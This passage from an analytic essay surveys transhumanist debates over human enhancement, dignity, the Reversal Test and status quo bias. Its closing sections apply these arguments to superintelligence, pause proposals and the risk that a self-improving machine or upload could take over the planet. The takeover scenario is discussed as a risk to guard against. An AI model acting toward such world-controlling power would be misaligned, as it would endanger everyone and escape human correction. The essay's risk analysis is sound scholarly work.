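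Agar thought Bostrom stretched Lewis's theory too far when he used it to argue that even critics of enhancement share the values behind it. *Citizen Cyborg* (2011), a post on the philosopher John Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, summarises the complaint. It is reasonable, because a person might need posthuman faculties to be perfectly acquainted with a posthuman life, and what she would want after acquiring them may reveal little about what she values today. Kass could also use the theory to claim that transhumanists would want to be mortal if they thought about it clearly enough.

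Bostrom named three conditions for the project:

- **Global security.** Humanity must avoid existential catastrophe, since extinct people cannot explore anything. He called this requirement "nonnegotiable".
- **Technological progress.** Ageing, disease and weak memories are hard to overcome without advanced tools.
- **Wide access.** Ideally everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman, and not only a small elite.

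About 150,000 people die every day, and Bostrom took this as a reason to move as quickly as possible, other things being equal. He argued that new posthumans would not make up for those deaths, any more than six billion new people would make up for killing the existing six billion. But he put security ahead of speed, since the two could conflict.

He left the choice of enhancements to individuals, because people have very different ideas of what would improve them, and because eugenicists and Soviet planners had done so badly when they tried to impose improvements on people. He accepted limits where one person's choice seriously affects others, but he did not think other people's disgust was normally a good enough reason for coercion. This view comes close to directly denying what Kass had said about repugnance.

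### Hughes on enhancement for everyone

Wide access is one of several conditions in Bostrom's essay, but Hughes made it the centre of a political programme. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) tried to persuade both libertarian transhumanists and left-wing opponents of biotechnology. He observed that until very recently most transhumanists had been libertarians, who paid little attention to equality, and that much of the left had turned against biotechnology.

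Hughes reminded the left that Marx and most other nineteenth-century socialists had expected science and industry to free people. Nazi eugenics, the atomic bomb and pollution had since made their successors suspicious of technology. Hughes thought they were blaming technology for the power relations surrounding it. He also argued that enhancement could remove some causes of inequality, for instance by guaranteeing everyone enough intelligence to be an active citizen.

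Hughes gave libertarians more practical arguments. He argued that only governments could guard against catastrophes from nanotechnology, engineered organisms or AI, because no company can insure itself against accidentally destroying the biosphere. Frightened voters would demand bans unless someone offered them credible regulation. They would also resist technologies that gave only rich families healthier and cleverer children, so he thought national health insurance should pay for enhancement. Posthumans would at first be a small minority and would need a strong democratic state to protect them. Hughes also found it odd that transhumanists who wanted to replace chance with design would admire the market because nobody had designed it.

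Hughes (2004) expanded the programme into a book, *Citizen Cyborg*. He wanted safe technologies, access for all and people's control over their own bodies, together with universal healthcare and a guaranteed basic income. In *Transhumanism's Vital Center*, Forman (2005) quotes Hughes describing this position as "regulation between resignation and relinquishment", meaning between accepting whatever the market produced and prohibition. The novelist Cory Doctorow, in Boing Boing's *Humanist transhumanism* (2005), admired the way Hughes joined social democracy to self-determination, and asked why consenting adults may do as they like with their bodies in the bedroom but not in the operating theatre.

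Libertarians were more critical. Reason's *Trans-Human Expressway* called the book "remarkably interesting yet wrongheaded". The transhumanist writer George Dvorsky reported a later charge by Bailey, the magazine's science correspondent, that Hughes and his allies had "fetishized" democratic decisions at the expense of minority rights. Bailey had a point, because a majority that can vote to pay for enhancement can also vote to forbid or require it. The publisher's description of the book lists "mandatory" technologies as a possibility, along with voluntary and forbidden ones. According to Forman, Hughes generally supported parents' right to adopt or refuse enhancements but balked at letting deaf parents engineer deafness in a child.

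Hughes's most direct answer to Fukuyama was to base rights on personhood. In *Humanism for personhood*, Hughes (2004) argued that what matters in human life is the capacity for thought, feeling and conscience, and that a being's genome matters no more than its sex or race. He used John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thing at different times and places. He called the view that rights depend on belonging to the human species "human-racism", and wanted citizenship for every person, "ape, human, posthuman, or machine".

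If rights depend on personhood, enhancement does not threaten them, because enhanced and unenhanced people are equally persons. But a test of personhood also excludes some humans. Hughes said that fetuses and the brain-dead fail it. A hostile reviewer in Betterhumans (2005) argued that newborn babies and people with profound cognitive disabilities would presumably fail too, and that universal human rights disappear once somebody has the power to decide which humans count. The reviewer inferred the part about babies, and a defender of personhood could protect them on other grounds. Still, the crude rule that Hughes rejected, which bases rights on species membership, has the advantage that nobody born to human parents has to pass a test.

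### Yudkowsky on life without an age limit

In 2007 Yudkowsky published a case for enhancement that needs no political programme or theory of value. He asked readers whether someone should rescue an unconscious six-year-old girl from a railway track, and whether someone should cure a 45-year-old man of a debilitating illness. Anyone who answers yes to both seems to accept a general rule that life is good and death is bad, and that health is good and sickness is bad. The rule doesn't mention age, so it implies that doctors should save a person of 95 from dying of old age, or restore one of 120 to full vigour, if medicine could do so.

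For this reason Yudkowsky described transhumanism as a simpler form of humanism. Someone who would save the girl but would not extend the life of a healthy 150-year-old has to make an exception, and then explain at what age life stops being good and why. A transhumanist applies the same rule at every age, regardless of when the treatment was invented. A stretcher, penicillin and gene therapy are all good if they save lives, and so are treatments not yet invented. Whether anyone can live for a million years is a question for science, he wrote, but whether it would be good to do so is an easy question. He made a similar argument for raising intelligence.

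Critics of enhancement can object that the rule is simple only because it leaves out the point in dispute. Everyone wants to save the girl, but that does not settle whether an endless life would contain the same goods as a finite one. Kass had argued that it would not. Yudkowsky listed happiness, laughter, challenge and learning among the good things, and held that they stay good in any quantity because he considered an upper bound an inelegant special case. But other good things, such as food and sleep, are good only up to a point, so an upper bound need not be arbitrary.

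The rule works better as a challenge to Kass. He and Yudkowsky agreed that people who want a few more years have no obvious place to stop. Kass thought this should make them reconsider, while Yudkowsky concluded that they should not stop. Yudkowsky also had the stronger position on individual patients, since Kass never claimed that any particular death was good. Kass worried about a society in which hardly anybody has to die, but doctors would create it by saving one patient at a time, and he did not convincingly explain which patient they should refuse.

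### Bostrom's reply to Fukuyama

Fukuyama's essay of 2004 named equality as transhumanism's possible first victim. In his reply to Fukuyama, written the same year, Bostrom reduced the argument to three assumptions:

1. There is a unique human essence.
2. Only individuals who have that essence can have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights.
3. The enhancements that transhumanists want would eliminate it.

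He cited biology as evidence against the existence of an essence. The human gene pool is always changing, and research has shown how much apes resemble people. He did not rely much on this argument, and went on to argue that the other two assumptions fail even if an essence exists.

Bostrom challenged the idea that moral value depends on a human essence by imagining a visitor from space who is conscious and capable of moral choice. He argued that nobody would deny her moral status because she lacked a human essence, and that it would be just as wrong to take rights away from people who had altered their own biology. He compared this to excluding people because of their sex or skin colour. Liberal democracies hold that people are equal under the law, not in their abilities, he wrote, and the law can treat people with greater abilities in the same way.

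He allowed that Fukuyama could avoid the problem by defining the essence broadly, as the capacity for moral agency, which the visitor would have. But people with better memories, longer lives and more control over their emotions would have it too, so enhancement would not destroy it. Fukuyama therefore faces a dilemma. A narrow essence, such as a particular set of genes, might not survive enhancement, but it is a poor basis for rights. Moral agency is a far better basis, and enhancement leaves it intact.

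This reply answers the claim that enhanced and unenhanced people could not have equal rights, but it is less successful against Fukuyama's prediction that they would not. His argument concerned the belief in a shared essence, which can hold a society together even if it is false. If the enhanced stopped believing that others were their equals, a philosopher's proof that they were wrong might not help much. Philosophical Disquisitions makes a similar point about Hughes's proposal, noting that slavery continued well after thinkers had rejected the case for it. Bostrom conceded that people might stigmatise or favour the enhanced, and said that societies would need to make enhancement widely available and affordable.

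He also left out another of Fukuyama's arguments, which none of the three assumptions covers. Fukuyama had asked whether transhumanists really comprehend "ultimate human goods" and had warned that good traits are bound up with bad ones. These would be reasons for caution even if everyone agreed about rights.

### Two kinds of dignity

Bostrom gave a fuller answer the next year in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, which he wrote with comments from Yudkowsky and Hanson. He distinguished the fear that posthumans would harm ordinary people from the fear that becoming posthuman would be degrading in itself, and focused mainly on the second. He thought laws and institutions could deal with most of the physical danger, though he made an exception for superintelligent machines.

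Kass had written that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanize him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might do so too. Bostrom replied that nature's gifts are sometimes poisoned, and gave cancer, malaria and dementia as examples. Kass had already said much the same to Sandel, so this point was not new to him. Kass had also asked for special respect for human nature, and Bostrom pointed out that human nature is a source of murder, rape, torture and racism. Anyone who wants to protect human nature therefore needs some standard besides nature to choose which parts deserve protection.

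Bostrom then discussed *Brave New World*, the novel Kass used to show where mastery over human nature leads. He argued that its citizens are not posthuman, since they have ordinary bodies and lifespans. Their rulers deliberately damage the intelligence of most of them before birth and condition nearly everyone not to want independence or individuality. He read the book as a story about a state that stunts people, the reverse of what transhumanists propose, and thought the best protection against such a state was to let individuals control their own bodies and reproduction.

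This describes the novel correctly, and it shows that Kass could not simply cite Huxley's book as a portrait of enhancement. But it does not answer Kass's worry that people might choose contentment over everything else without a dictator forcing them to, which freedom of choice would not prevent. Bostrom (2008) later accepted this danger in *Dignity and Enhancement*, warning that individuals might use mood-altering drugs to become so well adjusted that they lost their ideals, loves and hates. He still thought Kass had no evidence that this was inevitable.

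The argument about dignity depends on distinguishing two meanings of the word. Dignity can mean moral status, in particular an inalienable right to a basic level of respect. It can also mean excellence, the quality of being worthy or noble, which some people have more of than others.

Fukuyama feared that if posthumans gained moral status, others would lose some of theirs, perhaps infants, disabled people or everyone without enhancements. Bostrom found no evidence that moral status is a fixed quantity. Western societies had extended it to men without property, women and people who were not white, and he argued that they had not had to take it from anyone else. They could extend it again to posthumans, whether "flesh or silicon". Bostrom treated fetuses and patients with late-stage Alzheimer's disease as separate problems. That made his position easier to defend than Hughes's, because under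 Hughes's test of personhood some human beings lost moral status while others gained it.

Bostrom argued that posthumans could also have dignity in the sense of excellence. People already range from admirable to vicious, and he saw no reason why posthumans could not reach higher levels of moral excellence than anyone alive. Some might degrade themselves, but some people already lead unworthy lives, and a liberal society responds with education and persuasion instead of taking away their right to choose. He added that a hunter-gatherer might regard modern people as already posthuman, since they read, drive cars, telephone one another and live about three times as long as people did in the Pleistocene. None of this has taken away their dignity. The comparison is good evidence that great change need not degrade people, though modern people gained these advantages without altering the desires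 and emotions that Kass most wanted to protect.

### Rubin on dignity and limits

In March 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics, which Kass no longer chaired, published a volume of essays on human dignity that included Bostrom's *Dignity and Enhancement*. His essay examined dignity as excellence in more detail, drawing on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai. Kolnai associated dignity with composure, serenity and a certain distance from one's surroundings, and saw it in cats and bulls as well as people.

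Bostrom concluded that enhancement could raise or lower a person's dignity. Better self-control would raise it, while much greater compassion might lower it by upsetting the person's composure. A trait someone deliberately chose might be more her own than one she was born with. But taking a drug because of slick advertising would be undignified, whatever the drug did.

At the end of the essay he imagined a "Plastic World", whose superintelligent inhabitants can remake themselves and their surroundings almost at will. He thought that with suffering and injustice largely gone, they could pay more attention to subtler values, such as the dignity of a redwood forest. They would do so by limiting their own conduct, and this self-restraint would be their own dignity, a "dignity of the strong".

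The political scientist Charles Rubin answered Bostrom in the same volume, in a piece later published in The New Atlantis as *Commentary on Bostrom* (2008). Rubin argued that Kolnai, an anti-utopian Catholic, would have opposed the whole project. Kolnai thought dignity depended on enduring what one gets without necessarily coming to like it, and people who can change anything they dislike have nothing to endure. Rubin also doubted that the strong would restrain themselves, since a king who shows mercy usually has religious duties or knows that he may need mercy later. He compared Plastic World with George Orwell's remark that machines which do all the hard work would produce "little fat men" instead of athletes.

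Rubin was unfair to Bostrom in some respects. He wrote that Bostrom failed to confront Kolnai's warnings against utopia, but Bostrom quoted one of them at length and introduced Plastic World to answer it. Bostrom also said that posthumans would still have to deal with one another's choices, and admitted in a note that they might ignore the subtler values altogether.

Rubin's main point still holds after these corrections. A limit that people adopt, and can drop whenever they like, is different from one they have to live with. Bostrom himself said that dignity in Plastic World would not consist in defying the world, so he was offering a substitute for much of what Kolnai had described. The objection has little force against a better memory or another fifty years of life, which would leave people with plenty to endure. It applies to the most radical enhancements, but Bostrom could not dismiss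 it as remote, because those were the ones for which he had the highest hopes.

### Sandel's objection to designing children

Bostrom's 2005 paper does not discuss Sandel, but it comes closest to his subject in its replies to Habermas and the philosopher Hans Jonas, who feared that genetic design would put future generations in bondage to the dead. Bostrom replied to Jonas that later generations would have better technology and could undo whatever they disliked. To Habermas he replied that a child with chosen genes has as much choice about her life as a child with random ones, and possibly more, since health, talent and self-control give her more options overall. He also noted that people in the 1970s had wrongly predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation.

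These are good replies to the claim that design takes away a child's freedom, but Sandel had already abandoned that claim. He objected instead to the parents' attitude.

Bostrom also accused his opponents of a double standard. He wrote that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children more musical, nobody would want to ban it for fear that a child might one day feel programmed by her parents. This is a problem for Habermas's argument, but Sandel could accept the comparison. He already disapproved of parents who manage their children's every talent, and he might see the same ambition in a mother who played Mozart to make her child a violinist.

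Bostrom joked that if Mother Nature had been a real parent, she would have been in jail for child abuse and murder. This is a strong argument against leaving a child's health to chance. But Sandel thought parents should treat illness, so neither this argument nor Yudkowsky's rule about saving lives counts against his view.

Hughes's programme may strengthen Sandel's case. Public funding would answer the complaint that only the rich could afford enhancement, but Sandel had set that complaint aside. He was more worried about how much parents would be held responsible for. According to Betterhumans, Hughes wrote in *Citizen Cyborg* that parents are obliged to create enhanced children once the technology is safe and available.

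*Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"*, a First Things critique of Bostrom's paper, soon raised an objection much like Sandel's, that parents who designed their offspring would be fulfilling their own yearnings instead of accepting the child who came. Bostrom's claim that dignity does not depend on a person's causal origin partly answers this. A child whose parents chose her genes deserves love as much as any other child, and they might well give it to her. But neither side had evidence about whether they would love her as readily if she lacked the talents they had paid for.

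## Is preferring the present human condition a bias?

Nobody could know how a society of enhanced people would turn out, so supporters and opponents of enhancement both relied partly on intuition. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord argued that much of the opposition might come from status quo bias and proposed a way to detect it.

In "The Reversal Test" (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord supposed that doctors had a safe and affordable treatment for raising intelligence, and asked only whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. They left open whether some moral rule might forbid the treatment regardless of its consequences.

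### The evidence for status quo bias

In a 1991 study they cited, researchers asked electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable service than the other. In that group, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep what they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service.

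Nobody had assigned these customers to their groups at random, so some may have adapted their homes to the service they had. An earlier experiment by the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser avoids this problem. They asked people how they would invest an inheritance from a great-uncle. Some read only that they had inherited a sum of money, while others read that much of it was already in one of the available investments and that moving it would cost almost nothing. People chose an investment much more often when much of the money was already in it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser studied 486 students, according to *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025), and found the same tendency in questions about budgets and college jobs.

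One likely cause is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Most changes bring both, so a change can seem bad overall even when its gains are larger than its losses.

Bostrom and Ord counted a preference for the status quo as a bias only when people wrongly judge one state of affairs to be better than another because it is the existing one. In another experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90 per cent declined to swap. The students may have grown fond of their gifts, which is not a mistake. Bostrom and Ord also saw that critics could accuse them of the opposite bias, in favour of novelty, so they needed a test that did not depend on their own intuitions about enhancement.

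### The Reversal Test

The test has four steps:

1. Someone believes that raising some quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask her whether lowering it would also have bad consequences overall.
3. If she says yes, she has to explain why no change to the quantity would improve matters.
4. If she cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning behind it is mathematical. Let V(x) be how well a society does when average intelligence is x, and let the present average be 100. Someone who opposes change in both directions believes that V(90) and V(110) are both less than V(100). If they are right, the curve has a peak, or local optimum, near the present value. Most curves have few peaks, so it would be a coincidence for society to be at one unless something had put it there.

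Yudkowsky used an argument of the same form in his 2007 essay on transhumanism. He imagined a nine-year-old boy with an IQ of 120, which lead in his surroundings or a brain disease will gradually reduce to 110 unless somebody intervenes. The boy's sister has an IQ of 110, and a treatment without side effects could raise it to 120. Nearly everyone would protect the boy. Yudkowsky argued that if 120 is better than 110 for him, it is better for her too, and that anyone who thinks 110 is better should want to lower the boy's score.

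A critic who wants to protect both children's present scores would have to hold that each child already happens to have the ideal score, 110 for the girl and 120 for her brother. That is very hard to believe as a claim about intelligence. The critic could say instead that the parents would be preventing an injury to the boy but redesigning the girl, but this is an objection to what the parents do and does not show that the girl would be worse off.

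Some critics doubted that higher intelligence would benefit anyone if everyone had it. Bostrom and Ord quoted the social scientist Kean Birch, who had argued that if all parents chose intelligent children, none of the children would gain an advantage over the others. That is true of competition for places at a famous university but not of curing diseases, and people still benefit from being able to read when everyone around them can too. Birch (2008), in *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, replied to the reversal test and described the opponents' view that new technologies will not solve problems such as inequality.

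Bostrom and Ord had also applied the test to the objection that only the rich could afford the treatment. They asked whether society would be better off if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead. Anyone who says no has to explain why the present intelligence of the rich is best for everyone. Bostrom and Ord noted an exception for a person who is exactly average. A change in either direction would make society less equal, so her present position is the best one for equality.

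Bostrom and Ord conceded that Sandel's view may pass the test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now. The President's Council on Bioethics had more trouble passing. In *Beyond Therapy* it wondered whether people already live too long, but then said that it would not want to shorten the average lifespan and did not consider the present one ideal. Bostrom and Ord complained that the council dropped the subject there. Kass had asked people who wanted ten more years why they would stop at ten. Under the test, he would similarly have to explain why, if a limit on life is so valuable, a limit ten years earlier would not be better still.

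### Four defences of the present level

A critic can pass the test by giving a good reason to stay where we are, and Bostrom and Ord considered four.

Evolution might have optimised human traits. This plausibly explains why human hearts are the right size for human bodies, since natural selection would have removed people whose hearts were much too large or small, but it is a poor reason to think human intelligence is optimal. People now need numeracy and long periods of abstract concentration, which mattered little on the savanna. Large brains consumed scarce food and made birth dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution may also have missed useful combinations of mutations. And it favours whatever spreads genes, which has sometimes included cruelty.

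Another defence is that a change can take more money and effort than the result is worth. The United States, for example, might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. If people became more intelligent, schools would need new curricula and some games would become too easy. Bostrom and Ord answered that a society would make these adjustments once and benefit permanently. They accepted the defence in the case of a treatment that made everyone four inches taller, because people would have to replace clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit.

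Someone might also refuse a change because it could turn out very badly, even if the present level is probably not the best. Bostrom and Ord replied that it could also turn out much better than anyone expected, so uncertainty favours keeping the present level only when the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. They imagined a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. Its members could not have foreseen literature or humour. Greater intelligence might also help people prevent pandemics and other disasters, so refusing it has risks as well.

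The last defence depends on person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who exist now or will exist whatever we do, and have no general reason to create happier people in their place. A very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original one. Bostrom and Ord pointed out that nobody thinks it is bad for children to grow up, though they change enormously. Small enhancements do not raise this problem. Hardly anyone would choose to become a little less intelligent, for example by eating lead paint, so a person who also refuses to become a little more intelligent must believe that her present level is ideal for her.

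These replies are convincing if the increase is modest and the method is safe. The reply about risk depends most on Bostrom and Ord's assumption that the treatment is medically safe, which excludes the danger that would worry many patients first.

### The Double Reversal Test

Bostrom and Ord thought a second test could deal with all four defences at once. They asked readers to imagine that a poison has entered the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Surely, they argued, people should take it. Many years later the poison begins to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Bostrom and Ord asked whether people should then put more poison in the water to prevent this.

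Almost nobody would say yes. But leaving the water alone has the same result as if people had taken the therapy without ever being poisoned, so Bostrom and Ord concluded that there is a strong case for taking the therapy now.

The story separates two possible meanings of "the status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. A critic who appeals to the present level when the poison arrives, but to not intervening when the poison disappears, has changed her standard.

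The philosopher Christian Weidemann objected in 2009 that the Double Reversal Test can confuse matters, since for many enhancements the practical question is whether the benefits outweigh the burdens of transition. He was partly right, because the test leaves out the burden of acquiring greater intelligence, which people have already borne by the time the poison disappears. It does include the burdens of living with greater intelligence, which they would face once the poison was gone.

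Suppose that the long-run value of a society is 80 with the poison's damage, 100 at the present level and 103 at the enhanced level, and that the therapy's side effects and risk reduce that value by 5. With poison in the water, people should take the therapy, because 95 is better than 80. When the poison goes, they should keep their extra intelligence, because 103 is better than 100. But if there had never been any poison, they should have refused the therapy, because 98 is worse than 100. Someone can give all three answers without bias. The Double Reversal Test works for a treatment that has almost no drawbacks and is almost perfectly safe, but it loses force as the danger grows.

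### Nordmann and Clarke

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, rejected the whole approach in *If and Then* (2007). He thought that debates about enhancement treated remote possibilities as if they were about to happen. In his view, the Reversal Test offered a false choice between believing that human nature is already perfect and endorsing enhancement. He also thought it reversed the burden of proof. He wrote that people who want action on global warming have to produce evidence of the danger, but Bostrom and Ord expected those who would not prepare for an unknowable future to justify themselves. He compared this to creationists' demand for absolute proof of evolution.

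The charge of a false choice is unfair, because Bostrom and Ord described several ways to reject enhancement without believing that human nature is perfect. The comparison with creationism also fails. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, pointed out that creationists try to escape an enormous body of evidence, while no comparable evidence supports the opponents of enhancement.

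Nordmann made a better objection in a footnote. He argued that a human being is not a collection of parameters that can be optimised separately. Fukuyama had made a similar point when he linked jealousy with love. If traits fit together like the notches of a key, changing any one of them in either direction will do harm, and such peaks will be much more common than a curve for a single trait suggests. This could be a serious problem for changes to emotion or character. It is less serious for moderate increases in intelligence, because people already vary widely in it and those with an IQ of 120 do not seem to be harmed by it.

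Steve Clarke, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, took the test more seriously than Nordmann did. He argued that Bostrom and Ord had not described the burden of proof clearly enough, that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought, and that a critic can meet the burden in a way they had overlooked. His argument draws on a conservative view of human nature, in which people are selfish and favour their own group. Clarke doubted that biological treatments could change that, so more intelligence might make people better at harming one another. He also found the story of *Australopithecus* less convincing. An enhanced member of the tribe would probably live longer, but studies suggest that people in simple pre-industrial societies are at least as happy as people in industrial ones.

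The argument about selfishness is incomplete. If intelligence makes selfish people dangerous, then slightly less of it should make them safer, and the critic should welcome a decrease. A conservative can reply that laws and customs developed by trial and error among people of roughly present abilities, so a shift in either direction would disrupt them. This reply meets the burden without assuming that the present is ideal, but it is a better reason for going slowly than for refusing altogether. Societies have adapted to mass literacy and much longer lives, and few people would undo either.

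If people already have enough, as McKibben argues, they can prefer the present human condition without misjudging whether an enhanced one would be better. A family might likewise keep an old house while knowing they could afford a better one. This defense is reasonable when the loss is small, but it is much harder to accept when keeping things as they are means that people die of diseases they could have survived.

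### Does the test apply to superintelligence?

Nordmann used artificial intelligence as an example of an incredible future. Bostrom had written that people should consider the possibility of human-level machines by about 2050, and Nordmann saw this as another case of treating something as likely because nobody had proved it impossible. His example is less convincing now. By 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba had announced a plan to reach artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

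People in AI safety know the Reversal Test, and the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research in the field, has an entry on it. But nobody seems to have published an application of it to superintelligence or to a pause in AI development. Such an application could take the intelligence of the most capable minds on Earth as the quantity to be changed. Someone who opposes building superintelligence thinks raising it would be bad, and presumably thinks lowering it would be bad too. She then has to explain why the current level is better than both a higher and a lower one.

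Evolution gives no support to someone who opposes building superintelligence, since natural selection never acted on machines. Transition costs might be high, but the benefits would probably exceed them if everything went well. She has to rely mainly on risk, which is a much stronger objection here than against a safe treatment for human beings. Doctors could test such a treatment on a few volunteers in small doses, whereas superintelligence might come as a single large step, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Bostrom and Ord noted that the reversal test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum.

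The Double Reversal Test does not remove this defence. If a safe superintelligence already existed and had cured most diseases, few people would want to destroy it. That does not mean people should have built it when it had, say, a one in ten chance of killing them. They would be judging after the danger had passed, like the people in the story who have already had the therapy.

Recent proposals to stop the development of superintelligence rely on the defence from risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that researchers cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so governments should set conservative limits and stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, called for a ban until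 there is strong public support for building superintelligence and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do so safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A person could support either proposal while believing that a safe superintelligence would make the world far better.

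The test is harder to pass for people who are content with the present speed of AI development. If they think going faster would be reckless and going slower would be a serious mistake, they must explain how competing companies and governments arrived at the right speed without aiming for it. Supporters of a pause want to go slower, so they pass the test in the same way as Sandel.

Bostrom (2026) has since challenged the defence from risk in a different way. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Not building it is also dangerous, because people will go on dying of age and disease. In the paper's simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy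 of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the expected remaining life is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33 per cent.

The figure of 97 per cent is less alarming than it looks, because the model compares launching at once with never launching. When Bostrom added the option of waiting while researchers made the technology safer, an immediate launch was still the best choice in his models in many cases where the initial risk was low. At higher risks, the best choice was usually a delay, most often of less than ten years. Never launching was best only if the risk was extremely high and research did almost nothing to reduce it. Bostrom also accepted that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years,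 and allowing for this made the optimal delays somewhat longer.

All these models count only people who are alive today. In 2006 Bostrom and Ord had treated person-affecting ethics as an objection to enhancement, but here a version of it makes moving quickly look attractive, because it gives no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent. Bostrom warned at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it left out other important factors. In a discussion of the paper on LessWrong, he told a critic that the person-affecting view was not the one he would endorse all things considered.

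In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Counting future generations would change the result greatly. Bostrom himself had argued in 2003 that, if future generations count, even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe.

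## Would more capable beings endanger ordinary humans?

Bostrom and Ord imagined a treatment that was safe for the people who took it. Some critics of enhancement were more afraid of what enhanced people, or their descendants, might do to everyone else. Transhumanists generally thought this fear was exaggerated, but several of them came to hold a very similar fear about machines and founded AI safety on it.

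### A treaty to preserve the species

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argued that governments should use international criminal law against the danger from enhanced people. They expected that anyone who learned to clone people would soon try to improve the copies. If this succeeded, a new species or subspecies would emerge, whose members would probably see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans first. The scholars thought this potential for genocide so predictable that they called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

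Like Fukuyama, they thought that altering the human essence would threaten the foundation of human rights. Slavery and genocide count as crimes against humanity because they concern the whole species. They argued that cloning and inheritable genetic changes could be crimes against humanity "of a unique sort", but admitted that international law did not yet recognise them as such.

Annas and colleagues drafted a treaty that would have required governments to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or one whose genes had been deliberately altered. It did not cover gene therapy for existing patients. From environmentalists they took the precautionary principle, which requires whoever proposes a risky activity to show that it is likely to do more good than harm. They thought only a ban would put the burden of proof on enthusiasts, who would then have to change the law before they began.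 The ban had to be international because scientists can move to another country. They allowed that cloning might be justified in an extraordinary case, such as a catastrophe that left everyone sterile. They wanted a body representing everyone on Earth to make any decision to alter the species, so the ban would not necessarily be permanent.

The paper's evidence was too weak to justify the word "predictable." For the split into two species, the paper relied on a series of novels and a forecast by Lee Silver, the enthusiast whom McKibben also used. It had better support for its claim about who would get the improvements. It called equal access "pie in the sky" in a world where fewer than one person in ten had modern medical care.

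### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom answered such fears in his 2005 paper on posthuman dignity. He wrote that any society runs some risk that one group will enslave or slaughter another, and that modern societies guard against this with laws and the power to enforce them. These laws work even though citizens differ greatly in ability. People with serious disabilities already live alongside champion athletes and brilliant scientists, and Bostrom saw no reason why adding some enhanced people would tear such a society apart.

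He also doubted that humanity would split into two species. People would choose different enhancements, and some would choose more than others, so the enhanced and the unenhanced would overlap. Even if a clear line divided them, the stronger group might never act together. The tallest 90 per cent of the population don't join forces to kill or enslave the shortest tenth, though in principle they could.

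The example shows that a group can have the power to destroy another without wishing to use it. But tall people rarely think of themselves as a group. People do identify with a race, a religion or a caste, and they have enslaved others on those grounds. Enhancement might be like height or like caste. It would be more like caste if the changes were expensive and parents passed them on to their children. Bostrom's overlapping range is more likely if many modest enhancements spread gradually through the whole population.

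His point about institutions also holds only if nobody is strong enough to defy everyone else, because laws could not restrain such a person. Thomas Hobbes observed in the seventeenth century that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Someone with a superb memory who lived to 150 would still be vulnerable in this way. Bostrom's replies are adequate for enhancements of that size.

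### The exception for superintelligence

Bostrom then considered someone who wants to create, or "turn themselves into", a being so capable that it could take over the planet, alone or with a few others like it. He thought superintelligent machines might raise this concern in a few decades. In his view, the creator would have a duty to ensure that the being had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies, and the programmer of a supposedly friendly superintelligence should have to make a "strong case" that launching it would be safer than the alternative. This placed the burden of proof on the maker, as Annas and colleagues had done with genetic engineers. Bostrom called the scenario science fiction for the time being, and did not say who would judge the case or what would make it strong enough.

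He drew the line at the power to take over the world, so it did not simply separate machines from people. Since at least 2002 he had worried about uploads, human minds copied into computers. An upload might improve itself, as I. J. Good had expected machines to, and become superhuman while everyone else stayed roughly as they were. The future might then depend on what that one person happened to want.

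Genetic enhancement would proceed slowly, which is a good reason to worry about it less than about software. An engineered child would take about twenty years to grow up. Parents, teachers and courts would learn what such children were like before any of them held power, and lawmakers could forbid further changes if they turned out badly. A machine that improved its own design, or an uploaded mind, might not leave people that much time to respond.

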